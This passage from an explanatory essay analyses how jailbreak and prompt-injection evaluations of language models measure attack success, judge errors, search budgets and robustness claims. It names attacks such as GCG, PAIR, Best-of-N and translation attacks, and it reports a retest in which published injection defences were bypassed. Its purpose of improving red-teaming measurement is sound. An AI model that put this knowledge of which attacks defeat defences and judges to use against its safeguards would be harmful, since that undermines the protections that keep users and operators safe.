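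The evidence for the third row is mixed. Crescendo broke GPT-5 on 40 of 159 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49, a difference that could be due to chance. The 30-point gap between the models under XTeaming is too large to be chance. It is safer to conclude that the models' results are similar under Crescendo but differ widely under XTeaming.

In the last row, safety training seems to make Qwen3-4B more robust to PAIR and much less robust to GCG. But the GCG runs were very short. Each began with 20 exclamation marks and could replace only one per step, so at least ten remained at the end. A run of the usual 500 steps might give a different order.

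Changing the number of responses can also reverse which of two models has the higher attack success rate, even when the attack stays the same. This happened with Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B in the GCG tests by Beyer and colleagues. Comparing two models at one attempt is therefore weak evidence about how they would rank at 100 attempts, especially if their rates are close.

Even when the attack and budget are the same, the choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a fixed rule was used to judge success, but on 64% and 36% when a language model was used.

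## Does more search find more harm, or more errors by the judge?

More search usually finds more of both. Each extra attempt gives the target model another chance to comply and the judge another chance to mistakenly label a harmless response as harmful, and the success rate counts both as successes. When people have read the responses, the share of apparent successes that were false has ranged from about 1% to more than half.

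### How false positives add up

A judge's false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels harmful. If the target model never complies and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | over 99.9% |
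| 5% | 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a search with 1,000 attempts per request really succeeds on 40% of requests, and the judge's false-positive rate per attempt, f, is 0.1%. The judge will also record a false success on 63% of the remaining requests, so the reported rate is 40% + 0.63 × 60%, or 78%.

Judges' measured error rates are well above 0.1%. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels. The best judge, which splits each request into sub-questions and scores the answers separately, wrongly counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes in one test set and 3.9% in another. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports error rates of 4.8% for GPT-4 and 53.2% for a keyword rule, on 100 responses.

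The rate of false successes per attempt is probably lower in a long search, because most failures are plain refusals, which a good judge rarely marks as successes. Errors may also cluster on certain requests. False successes would then grow more slowly than the formula predicts, as real successes do when requests differ in difficulty.

Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses per unchanged request from Llama 2 7B and scored them with three judges. The first is a keyword rule that counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a fine-tuned classifier. The third is a Qwen3 model that follows the instructions of StrongREJECT, a judge that rates how specific and convincing an answer is.

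| Judge | Success with 1 response | Success with 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions | 0% | 50% |
| Manual check | not reported | about 42% |

With one response per request, the keyword rule passed nothing, so it produced no false positives. With 100, it passed at least one response for every request, but some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The manual check found that more than half of these successes were false. That check was informal and relied on one author's judgement, but its results largely matched the Qwen3 judge's. Both suggest that the extra attempts also found real harm, on roughly 40% to 50% of requests.

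### Why resistant models collect more false successes

A judge's *precision* is the share of the responses it passes that are really harmful. It depends on the target model as well as the judge. If a share α of all responses is harmful, and the judge passes a share t of the harmful ones and f of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\alpha}{t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)}.$$

With t = 90% and f = 1%, precision is 99% when half of the responses are harmful, but only 8% when one in a thousand is. The judge's "harmful" verdicts are therefore much less reliable on a model that rarely complies.

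Hughes and colleagues read the responses that their judge had flagged as harmful in the Best-of-N tests, and found that the share of wrong flags varied widely between models. It was 1% for GPT-4o, 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43% for a Llama model with the Circuit Breakers defence. They call these figures false positive rates, but they read only flagged responses, so the figures must be shares of the flags, not of all harmless responses.

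After the human check, Best-of-N's success rate was 52% against the defended Llama model and 94% against an undefended one, where 6% of the judge's flags were wrong. Adding the rejected successes back gives about 91% and 100%, so the defence would have looked almost useless without the human check. The defended model's low compliance rate may not be the only reason for the errors. Circuit Breakers trains a model to respond to harmful requests with incoherent text, which may also cause the judge to make mistakes.

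The 52% may in turn be too low. Best-of-N stops at the first response the judge counts as a success. If a person later rejects that response, the request counts as a failure, even though further attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues say this makes some of their curves level off misleadingly. To reduce the problem, they had the program ignore responses of 50 words or fewer and those that barely differed from the request.

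### Errors that come from the attack itself

With best-of-N sampling, more attempts produce more false successes even if the judge's error rate stays the same. An attack that uses the judge's score to improve its prompts can also raise the error rate. For example, if a judge wrongly marks 1% of all harmless responses as harmful but 60% of harmless numbered lists, a search that keeps high-scoring prompts may drift towards prompts that produce lists, whether or not the lists are harmful.

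*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how reliable judges are, calls the first problem implicit judge hacking and the second explicit judge hacking. It gives REINFORCE-GCG as an example of explicit judge hacking because a judge's scores guide that search. The paper lists PAIR among the attacks that work independently of a judge, although it also describes PAIR as using feedback from a judge.

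The evidence for explicit judge hacking is limited. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 64% of the time for GCG and 48% of the time for REINFORCE-GCG (chance would be 50%). This fits the idea that REINFORCE-GCG produces more misleading responses, but the difference could have other causes.

An attack can also mislead a judge without any optimization. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and keeps the highest-scoring of the four responses. Across three target models, its success rate was 96.0% under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first among eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Vicuna merely translated the request back into English in 31 of its 50 final responses.

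Changing the search can reverse a ranking even when the judge stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request:

| Set-up on Vicuna, Qwen3 judge | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

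For rewriting, the revision changed both the number of separate searches and the total number of responses, so we can't tell from the test how much of the reversal each change caused. Nobody labelled the responses, so judge errors may also have contributed to DeepInception's rise. But for errors alone to explain it, the judge would have to count about 16% of harmless responses as harmful, roughly three to four times the rate of the best judge in Mu's comparison.

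### What *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has far more human labels than these studies. It applied five attacks (repeated direct requests, GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N) to 100 HarmBench requests and four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT judged the responses first. People then rated 6,642 of the responses it had passed, using a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

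The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642. The percentages were probably swapped, because the paper also reports fewer responses at higher ratings. If so, people judged 78% of the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as harmful to be harmless, but if the counts were swapped instead, that share is 22%.

Four other judges then rated 2,746 of these responses, half of which were harmful. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's.

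The sample contains only responses that StrongREJECT had already passed, so these figures don't describe how the judges perform on all responses. Labelling the rest would have taken a lot of work, since Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and most of them fail. But omitting them removes the easy cases. If a judge correctly rejects 900 plain refusals and guesses on 100 difficult responses, its accuracy is 95% overall but 50% on the difficult ones. The sample also lacks harmless responses that StrongREJECT rejected but other judges would pass, so it can't show how precise those judges are on their own successes.

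In Mu's test set that includes refusals, HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of responses. The absence of refusals doesn't fully explain the gap between the two studies, because a newer model with StrongREJECT's instructions still agreed with people 93.0% of the time on Mu's other set, which has no explicit refusals. The sample in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was probably much harder to judge because it included only responses that had passed a judge.

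The paper corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In its main example, this moves Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest, though the chart gives no exact values. The correction treats each request as if it had only one positive, meaning a response that the judge counted as a success. Suppose 20% of positives are real and a request has ten of them. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one is real is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The drop therefore shows that a single Best-of-N positive is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the attack rarely works. The attack's 78% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet already excludes the false positives that people found.

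### Corrections and their costs

The most reliable way to catch the judge's false positives is to have people read every apparent success, which is practical if a judge filters the responses first. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) used GPT-4o as the filter. For automated attacks, GPT-4o missed none of the responses that people had labelled harmful, but it passed many that they rejected. It missed some harmful responses when human red-teamers had written the attacks, so evaluators need to check the filter on each kind of attack. Human review also exposes people to disturbing material, and if the search stops at its first positive, someone has to resume it after every rejection.

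Collecting several positives per request takes more attempts but makes it more likely that at least one is real. If 22% of positives are real and the errors are independent, that chance rises from 22% with one positive to 71% with five and 92% with ten. This helps explain why correcting for judge errors barely lowered AutoDAN's success rate when Beyer and colleagues read 50 responses per prompt. The gain is smaller if the judge repeats the same mistake on one request. Requiring a strict minimum number of positives also excludes rare successes. If one attempt in 1,000 works, collecting five real positives takes about 5,000 attempts.

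Asking the same judge about a response several times removes only random errors. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. In a test with only ten prompts, this lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points and left the ranking of the attacks unchanged. When they set the judge to answer without randomness, the ten verdicts were always the same and the drop disappeared. The rule can also reject real successes, because a judge that recognizes a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

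Correcting for precision requires a sample of human labels. With 100 labels and a precision near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The evaluator needs a new sample for each combination of attack and target model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured a precision of 83.5% for a dedicated classifier on 596 labelled responses from HarmBench. Applying that figure to a model that almost never complies could leave most of the false successes in the total. The correction also ignores harmful responses that the judge missed, and it doesn't show which successes were false.

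A second judge that the search doesn't use protects against errors that the search learned to exploit. Mazeika and colleagues supply one classifier to guide attacks and another for the final count, and forbid optimizing against the second. This makes the guidance slightly worse, since the first classifier agrees with people on 88.6% of responses and the second on 93.2%. The second judge must also be accurate. *Red-Bandit* (2025) trains its attacker with one judge and counts successes with others, but one of those is a keyword rule.

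If the first judge records a false success on 63% of requests and the second wrongly accepts 5% of those, false successes remain on 3% of requests. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, they remain on 32%. Judges often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three judges were all wrong about a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. HarmBench's two classifiers may also share errors, because one was trained on half of the other's training data. Requiring several judges to agree, as MT-JailBench does, may therefore remove fewer errors than it would if the judges made mistakes independently. Evaluators still need some human labels to measure how many errors remain.

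## What does a failed search show about a model?

A measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the share of requests that have a working input. If an attack really works on 30% of requests, a stronger search that keeps those successes can raise the figure but not lower it.

A search's success rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and it can be very low. Against Llama models with the Circuit Breakers defence, a 250-step GCG search with one response per request succeeded on only 2% of requests, while Best-of-N reached 52%. An attacker model that Nasr and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 100%. The tests differed in other ways too, so these figures don't measure exactly how much stronger each attack was, but the 2% greatly understated how vulnerable the models were.

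False positives from the judge may push the measured success rate above the true rate, so the measured rate is not always a lower bound. A small test set may also happen to contain unusually easy requests, which would raise the measured rate too.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the relationship as

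$$\underline{\delta}(x) \le \delta^*(x) \le \overline{\delta}(x),$$

where δ* is the largest harmful change in the model's output that any allowed change to the input x can cause. An attack gives the lower bound. Only a certificate, which is a proof that covers every allowed input, gives the upper one. Computing δ* exactly is NP-hard in most practical cases, so no known method does it efficiently for large models. A failed search leaves the lower bound where it was and doesn't affect the upper bound at all.

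### What n failures rule out

Failures still provide some statistical evidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of a simple rule for complications they haven't yet seen. After n operations without the complication, the 95% confidence interval for its risk extends up to 3/n, provided n is above 30. The same rule of three applies to n independent attempts on a request. If the true success probability is p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

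$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Failed attempts | Upper limit on success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

A failed search gives only a weak guarantee. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, 100 failures put the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate at about 3% per attempt. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so an evaluator can't rule out that the next attacker will very likely succeed with the same number of attempts of the same kind. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million failures.

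The attempts must also be independent. A PAIR test with 30 streams of three attempts makes 90 attempts, but the later ones in each stream depend on the earlier ones. The evaluator should therefore count 30 runs, which gives an upper limit on the success rate of 9.5% per run instead of 3.3% per attempt. This limit applies only to more attempts of the same kind, not to a better attack.

### Would the attack have worked on a weaker model?

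How much a failure should change our minds depends on what the attack would have done to a weak model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses. If the model is weak, each trial succeeds with probability q₁, and if it is robust, with the lower probability q₀. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is weak are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

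Finding no harmful answers on a fixed set of prompts is good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. For example, the test set AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a weak model gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts and a robust one to 0.5%, finding none in 520 lowers the odds that the model is the weak one to about 7% of their earlier value. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers them only to 77%.

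An attack gives much better evidence when it separates weak models from robust ones more sharply. Suppose one run breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of robust ones. A single failed run lowers the odds that the model is weak ninefold. The test with the rarer failures would need about 4,400 prompts to lower them as much. An attack that breaks 5% of weak models and 1% of robust ones lowers the odds by just 4% when it fails. Kaur chose such rates for illustration, and nobody knows the true rates for a new defence.

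An evaluator can check a failed attack by running it on a similar model without the defence. If it fails there too, its failure on the defended model is little evidence that the defence works. Removing every limit on the attack is a useful check for image classifiers but not for chatbots. Schwinn and colleagues point out that even unlimited attacks on chatbots often fail unless people put considerable work into them.

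### Estimating what the search has missed

The rule of three doesn't account for where the failed runs ended. If 50 runs end at the same two local optima, the search has probably found most of what it can reach. If they end at 40 different ones, it has probably missed a lot.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1987), in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, turned this idea into a formula. Their search starts from points drawn uniformly at random, so the chance that a run ends at a particular optimum equals the share of starting points in its basin of attraction. They assume that, before the first run, every number of optima is equally likely, and so is every way of dividing the starting points among them. If n runs have found w distinct optima, and n is greater than w + 2, the basins found so far have an expected total share of

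$$\frac{(n-w-1)(n+w)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the expected undiscovered share:

$$\frac{w(w+1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For 50 runs and ten optima, this is 110/2,450, or 4.5%, which is also the probability that the next run ends at a new optimum. With two optima it would be 0.2%, and with 40, 67%. The rule of three gives a limit of 5.8% on the success rate per run in all three cases.

A search may have missed some optima even when the undiscovered share is small. In the example with ten optima, the expected total under the same model is 12.9, and the probability that there are only ten is about 10%. Any missing optima probably have small basins, but one could be the prompt that works.

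Boender and Rinnooy Kan used these results to decide when to stop. One rule stops when the estimated number of optima, rounded to a whole number, equals the number found. If a search has found ten optima, this rule stops it after 233 runs in total, provided no run finds an eleventh. Another rule weighs the undiscovered share against the effort of more runs. After 50 runs and ten optima, one more run is expected to reduce the undiscovered share by 0.14 percentage points. If the loss from stopping early is proportional to that share, the extra run is worthwhile when missing everything would be worse than the effort of about 730 runs.

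The 4.5% is a share of starting points, not of working prompts. An evaluator who starts every run from a role-play template learns only what this particular search can reach from role-play templates. If no starting point leads to a working prompt, that prompt's share is zero, and the evaluator will not find it however many runs they make. The evaluator needs a new count for a different search or a different set of templates.

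Counting distinct optima is also hard in text. In a problem with continuous variables, two runs that reach the same optimum end at almost the same point. But two adversarial suffixes can differ in every token and still affect the model in the same way, and a GCG run often uses up its steps before reaching an optimum. If the evaluator counts every different string, 50 runs will probably give 50 "optima", and the formula doesn't apply. If the evaluator groups the strings instead, the result depends mostly on how finely they are grouped. Sorting them into 25 groups gives an undiscovered share of 27%, and sorting them into ten gives 4.5%.

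### Failures too rare to sample

Other researchers try to estimate the probability of failures that ordinary testing would almost never produce. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by sampling 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% with a single greedy response to 74.0% with all 10,000 samples. On Phi-4, it rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The true shares may be considerably lower, because the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge used to score the responses produces false positives, which add up over so many samples.

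Sampling on this scale is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used *importance sampling*. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers by altering its internal activations, then sample k responses from the copy. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of response xᵢ under the original model and the steered copy, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge calls it harmful. For example, if 100 of 500 responses are harmful and each is 1,000 times as likely under the copy, the estimate is 0.2/1,000, or 0.02%. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

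The estimates changed greatly when another model reworded the requests without trying to attack. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.15% with the worst of 25 rewordings. Ten thousand samples are enough to detect the larger probability but not to confirm the smaller one. Many failed attempts with one wording are therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to another wording.

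Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input would make a very small model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Measuring them took about four billion samples, while each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the token, in one case by adapting GCG, and then adjusted their estimates to account for the search.

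Such an estimate depends on the search finding something. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that input searches often find nothing for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of zero. The alternative is to fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal activations and calculate how much of it would produce the token. This doesn't require finding an input that produces the token, but it was less accurate than input searches in Wu and Hilton's tests. Parulekar and Liu's improved version of this method often did better than the earlier one when over- and underestimates counted equally. Both studies used tiny models and single tokens, so they don't yet show that the approach works for harmful answers from a chatbot.

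*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SABER forecasts the effect of more attempts per request, while this paper's method forecasts the effect of more queries. It measures each query's probability of producing a harmful output, then extrapolates the trend among the ten highest probabilities. For example, if the top 1% of 1,000 queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when queries become ten times rarer. If it shrinks by a third for each of the next two tenfold steps, the most dangerous of 100,000 queries will have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

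Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it can't predict what an adaptive attacker will find.

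### The 2025 retest of published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences again, and their results show how misleading failed attacks can be. Several of the defences were meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email.

| Defence | Earlier result | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) and Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's task) | Success rate as low as 1% with fixed attacks | Above 95% for both |
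| MetaSecAlign (trains the model on examples of attacks) | Success rate of 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel (tests whether an input distracts a second model) | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |

The researchers measured the 1% themselves using a benchmark's ready-made attacks, while the other earlier results come from the papers that proposed the defences. Attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters they tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Against a defence called MELON, a search given no information about it succeeded 76% of the time, and one given information about how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

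The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors don't explain these results. On a selected subset of cases, the stronger automated search succeeded in 69%, while human red-teamers collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people took part in the competition, so the effort wasn't equal. Still, a developer who relied on the automated search would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses in that subset.

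The retest deliberately didn't limit computation because it was meant to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Whether that is the right question depends on what robustness means.

### Robustness as the absence of any working input

On the strictest definition, a model is robust only if no allowed input makes it misbehave. The best argument for this definition is that an attacker needs only one success, which others can then copy even if it took months to find. Searches also get better and cheaper, so a weakness that is too expensive to find today may not be next year. And if a single success could cause a catastrophe, a low success rate is little reassurance when a model answers billions of queries.

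Only a proof that covers every allowed input can establish robustness in this sense, however many attacks fail. Researchers have such proofs for some small image classifiers, but Schwinn and colleagues note that most of the methods for producing them didn't scale even to large image datasets. Language models are bigger, and neither the allowed inputs nor "harm" has an agreed mathematical definition.

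The definition also needs a threshold, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible response, including harmful ones, some tiny probability. A realistic claim would be that no allowed input raises the probability of harm above, say, one in a billion.

Current formal methods can't prove that a model has no weaknesses either. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate guaranteed bounds on the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Their program explores the tree of possible responses token by token and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. If it finds two separate branches with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.04%, the total probability of harm is at least 0.14%, assuming the judge is right. This is again a lower bound, so it can prove that a weakness exists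 but can't rule one out. Their upper bound comes from ordinary sampling and, like the rule of three, holds only at a chosen confidence level.

### Robustness as the cost of finding one

The alternative is to call a model robust if finding a working input would take too much computation. Wu and Hilton's example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input shows why this makes sense. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string. If one particular string were harmful, the model would fail the strict definition because some input almost certainly produces that string, even though no attacker could find it. The probability that a random input produces the string is still easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

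Much of practical security works this way. A password is useful even though someone could guess it, because guessing takes too long. Defining robustness by the cost of an attack also gives developers credit for progress. A defence that raises the price of an attack from $10 to $100,000 would deter most attackers and give the operator more time to notice the rest, but under the strict definition the model would be equally broken with or without it.

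A failed search doesn't establish a minimum cost for attacking a model. A successful $100 attack shows that the cheapest attack costs at most $100, but after a $10,000 search fails, another method might still succeed for $100. Guaranteeing a minimum cost would require a proof about every possible method, including those nobody has invented. Cryptographers generally don't have such proofs either. They often show instead that breaking a system would require solving a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve efficiently for decades. No comparable result exists for a chatbot's refusals. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, but they don't consider it cryptographically secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in 24 hours.

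The cost definition is most useful when a successful prompt is hard to reuse, for example because it works on only one request or because the operator can quickly block it. It is least useful for models with public weights, because an attacker can search for prompts in private for as long as they like and the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

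## How should a robustness claim state the search effort behind it?

Nobody can prove how little effort a successful attack on a chatbot would take, but evaluators can report how hard they searched and what they found. A good robustness claim gives attack success rates at several search budgets, measures those budgets in a unit that suits the attacker, and describes the search in enough detail for others to repeat it. Some published tests now meet part of this standard.

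### Units of effort

| Unit | Best use | What a reader can't see from it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Showing how many chances the judge had to record a success | Work between attempts, such as the 256,000 forward passes behind one GCG suffix |
| Calls to the target model | Showing how visible the attack is to the operator | The length of each call, and work done on other models |
| Computation | Comparing attacks on models that attackers run themselves | Which model did the work, and how much the operator could see |
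| Money | Judging who could afford the attack | Price changes, and work that nobody paid for |
| Expert hours | Describing manual red-teaming | The experts' skill, tools and access |
| Elapsed time | Showing how long the operator has to react | How many searches ran in parallel |

The same search can cost more money but take less time. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, or $16 in a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. An evaluator who switched to fast mode would report a higher cost and a shorter running time, even though the model's robustness had not changed.

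What experts can find in an hour of testing depends heavily on their access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours on the model and sent over 6,500 requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had much more than ordinary access when it looked for jailbreaks in OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe the others separately. An hour with that access could achieve as much as many hours without it, so the number of hours means little unless the report also describes the access.

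### Counting calls or counting computation

Researchers disagree about which unit should come first. Ehghaghi and colleagues favour computation because some calls take far more of it to prepare than others. They borrow computer security's idea of a *work factor*, the computational effort an adversary needs to break a system. They estimate that one pass through a model takes about 2NL arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. This count doesn't depend on the processor or how efficiently the program uses it, and anyone who knows the hardware can convert it into energy, time or money.

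He et al. prefer to measure search effort in calls to the target model, which outsiders can count even when they can't measure a closed model's computation. Operators also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious ones, so two attacks that use the same amount of computation may carry very different risks of detection.

A computation total can also mislead when all the numbers are known. In one test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the target had half a billion parameters, while the judge had 8 billion and read more text than the target wrote. By their formula, the judge accounted for over 90% of the computation in the template attack. An attacker who read the answers personally would avoid nearly all of that computation. Totals also depend on the target's size. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the half-billion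 version. Part of this increase comes from the larger model needing about 14 times as much arithmetic per pass, rather than from better refusals.

A count of calls to the target model leaves out any work the attacker does elsewhere. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on one open model and then used them on another, Qwen3-8B, where the suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests. Qwen3-8B's operator would have seen only the finished suffixes.

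Evaluators can report search effort in more than one unit. He and colleagues report calls to the attacker model separately from calls to the target. An outsider who tests a closed model can do the same, and add the computation used on their own machines. For a model with public weights, computation is the more useful main unit, because no operator monitors the calls. The developer of a closed model knows the model's size, so it could publish both calls and computation.

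### Fixed budgets, fixed targets and expected running time

Optimization researchers have long had to compare searches that sometimes fail. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a benchmarking platform for such comparisons and distinguishes two kinds of test. A *fixed-budget* test gives every search the same budget and measures how good the result is. A *fixed-target* test sets a goal and measures how much effort each search needs to reach it.

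They prefer fixed targets because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning, while "half the loss" usually doesn't, since nobody knows in general how much harder it is to halve a loss. This is a good reason not to compare suffix attacks by their losses, but a weaker objection to comparing them by success rate, because the share of requests broken within 100 calls is meaningful in itself.

A search may never reach a fixed target. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the computation needed for 50% success, and record it as infinite if an attack doesn't reach that rate within ten steps. PAIR had reached 42% on one version of Tulu 3 after ten steps, so it might have needed only a few more. Hansen and colleagues treat the effort spent in a failed run as a lower bound on the effort needed, which is more accurate.

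A curve of success rate against budget shows both the success rate at a given budget, such as 100 calls, and the budget needed to reach a given rate, such as 50%. Ehghaghi and colleagues use an example to illustrate why one point on the curve isn't enough. Two models receive the same harmful request, and one complies on the first attempt while the other complies on the tenth. The attack success rate at ten attempts is 100% for both.

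For a search that someone can restart, the *expected running time* combines the success rate and the cost in one number. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 runs on one request, with a limit of 100 calls per run. Five runs succeed, after 40 calls on average, and the other 15 use all their calls. The total is

$$5 \times 40 + 15 \times 100 = 1{,}700 \text{ calls},$$

and dividing by the five successes gives 340 calls per success. Auger and Hansen's restart formula gives the same result, since an attacker can expect three failed runs of 100 calls and then a successful one of 40. A paper that averaged only the successful runs would report 40 calls, less than an eighth of what an attacker should expect to need.

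Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the expected running time. With five successes, the 95% confidence interval for a run's success probability is about 9% to 49%. If successful runs take 40 calls, the expected running time could be between about 140 and 1,100 calls. Hansen and colleagues warn that even four successes in 15 runs don't differ significantly from none in 15.

The call limit on each run also affects the number of calls per success. If each of the five successes came within the first 60 calls of its run, a limit of 60 would have lowered the total to 1,100 calls, or 220 per success. A report that gives a figure of 340 calls per success therefore has to state the limit.

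If all 20 runs fail, the expected running time is undefined. If the runs are independent, the evaluator can still say with 95% confidence that a run succeeds less than 14% of the time, which means restarting this search would take at least 620 calls per success on average.

A similar calculation works for a whole test set. He et al. report the average number of calls per request, counting 100 calls for each request that an attack fails to break. Dividing this average by the success rate gives the number of calls made per request broken. The table shows the results for their tests of gpt-oss-120b on 200 HarmBench requests.

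| Attack | Success within 100 calls | Average calls per request | Calls per request broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 97.0% | 7.1 | 7 |
| Best-of-N | 71.0% | 60.9 | 86 |
| PAIR | 30.5% | 78.8 | 258 |
| TAP | 22.5% | 85.7 | 381 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0% | 100.0 | none broken in 20,000 calls |

TAP made 1.4 times as many calls as Best-of-N per request on average, but 4.4 times as many per request broken, because most of its calls went to requests that it never broke.

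The last column describes an attacker who is satisfied with any success in the test set. Someone who wants an answer to one hard request could need far more calls. Hansen and colleagues point out that a single very hard problem can dominate an average. If 19 requests take ten calls each and one takes 10,000, the mean is about 510 calls, which is far from the number needed for any of them. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break one model varied up to fivefold between categories of harm, so a separate curve for each category is more informative than one average.

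### What a report should contain

In their position paper, Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. If two attacks differ in both, a reader can rank them only when one has a higher success rate and a smaller budget. Most papers instead report the one setting that gives their method its highest success rate. GCG, for example, looks inefficient partly because researchers usually run it for the full default number of steps, although it can achieve substantial success in far fewer.

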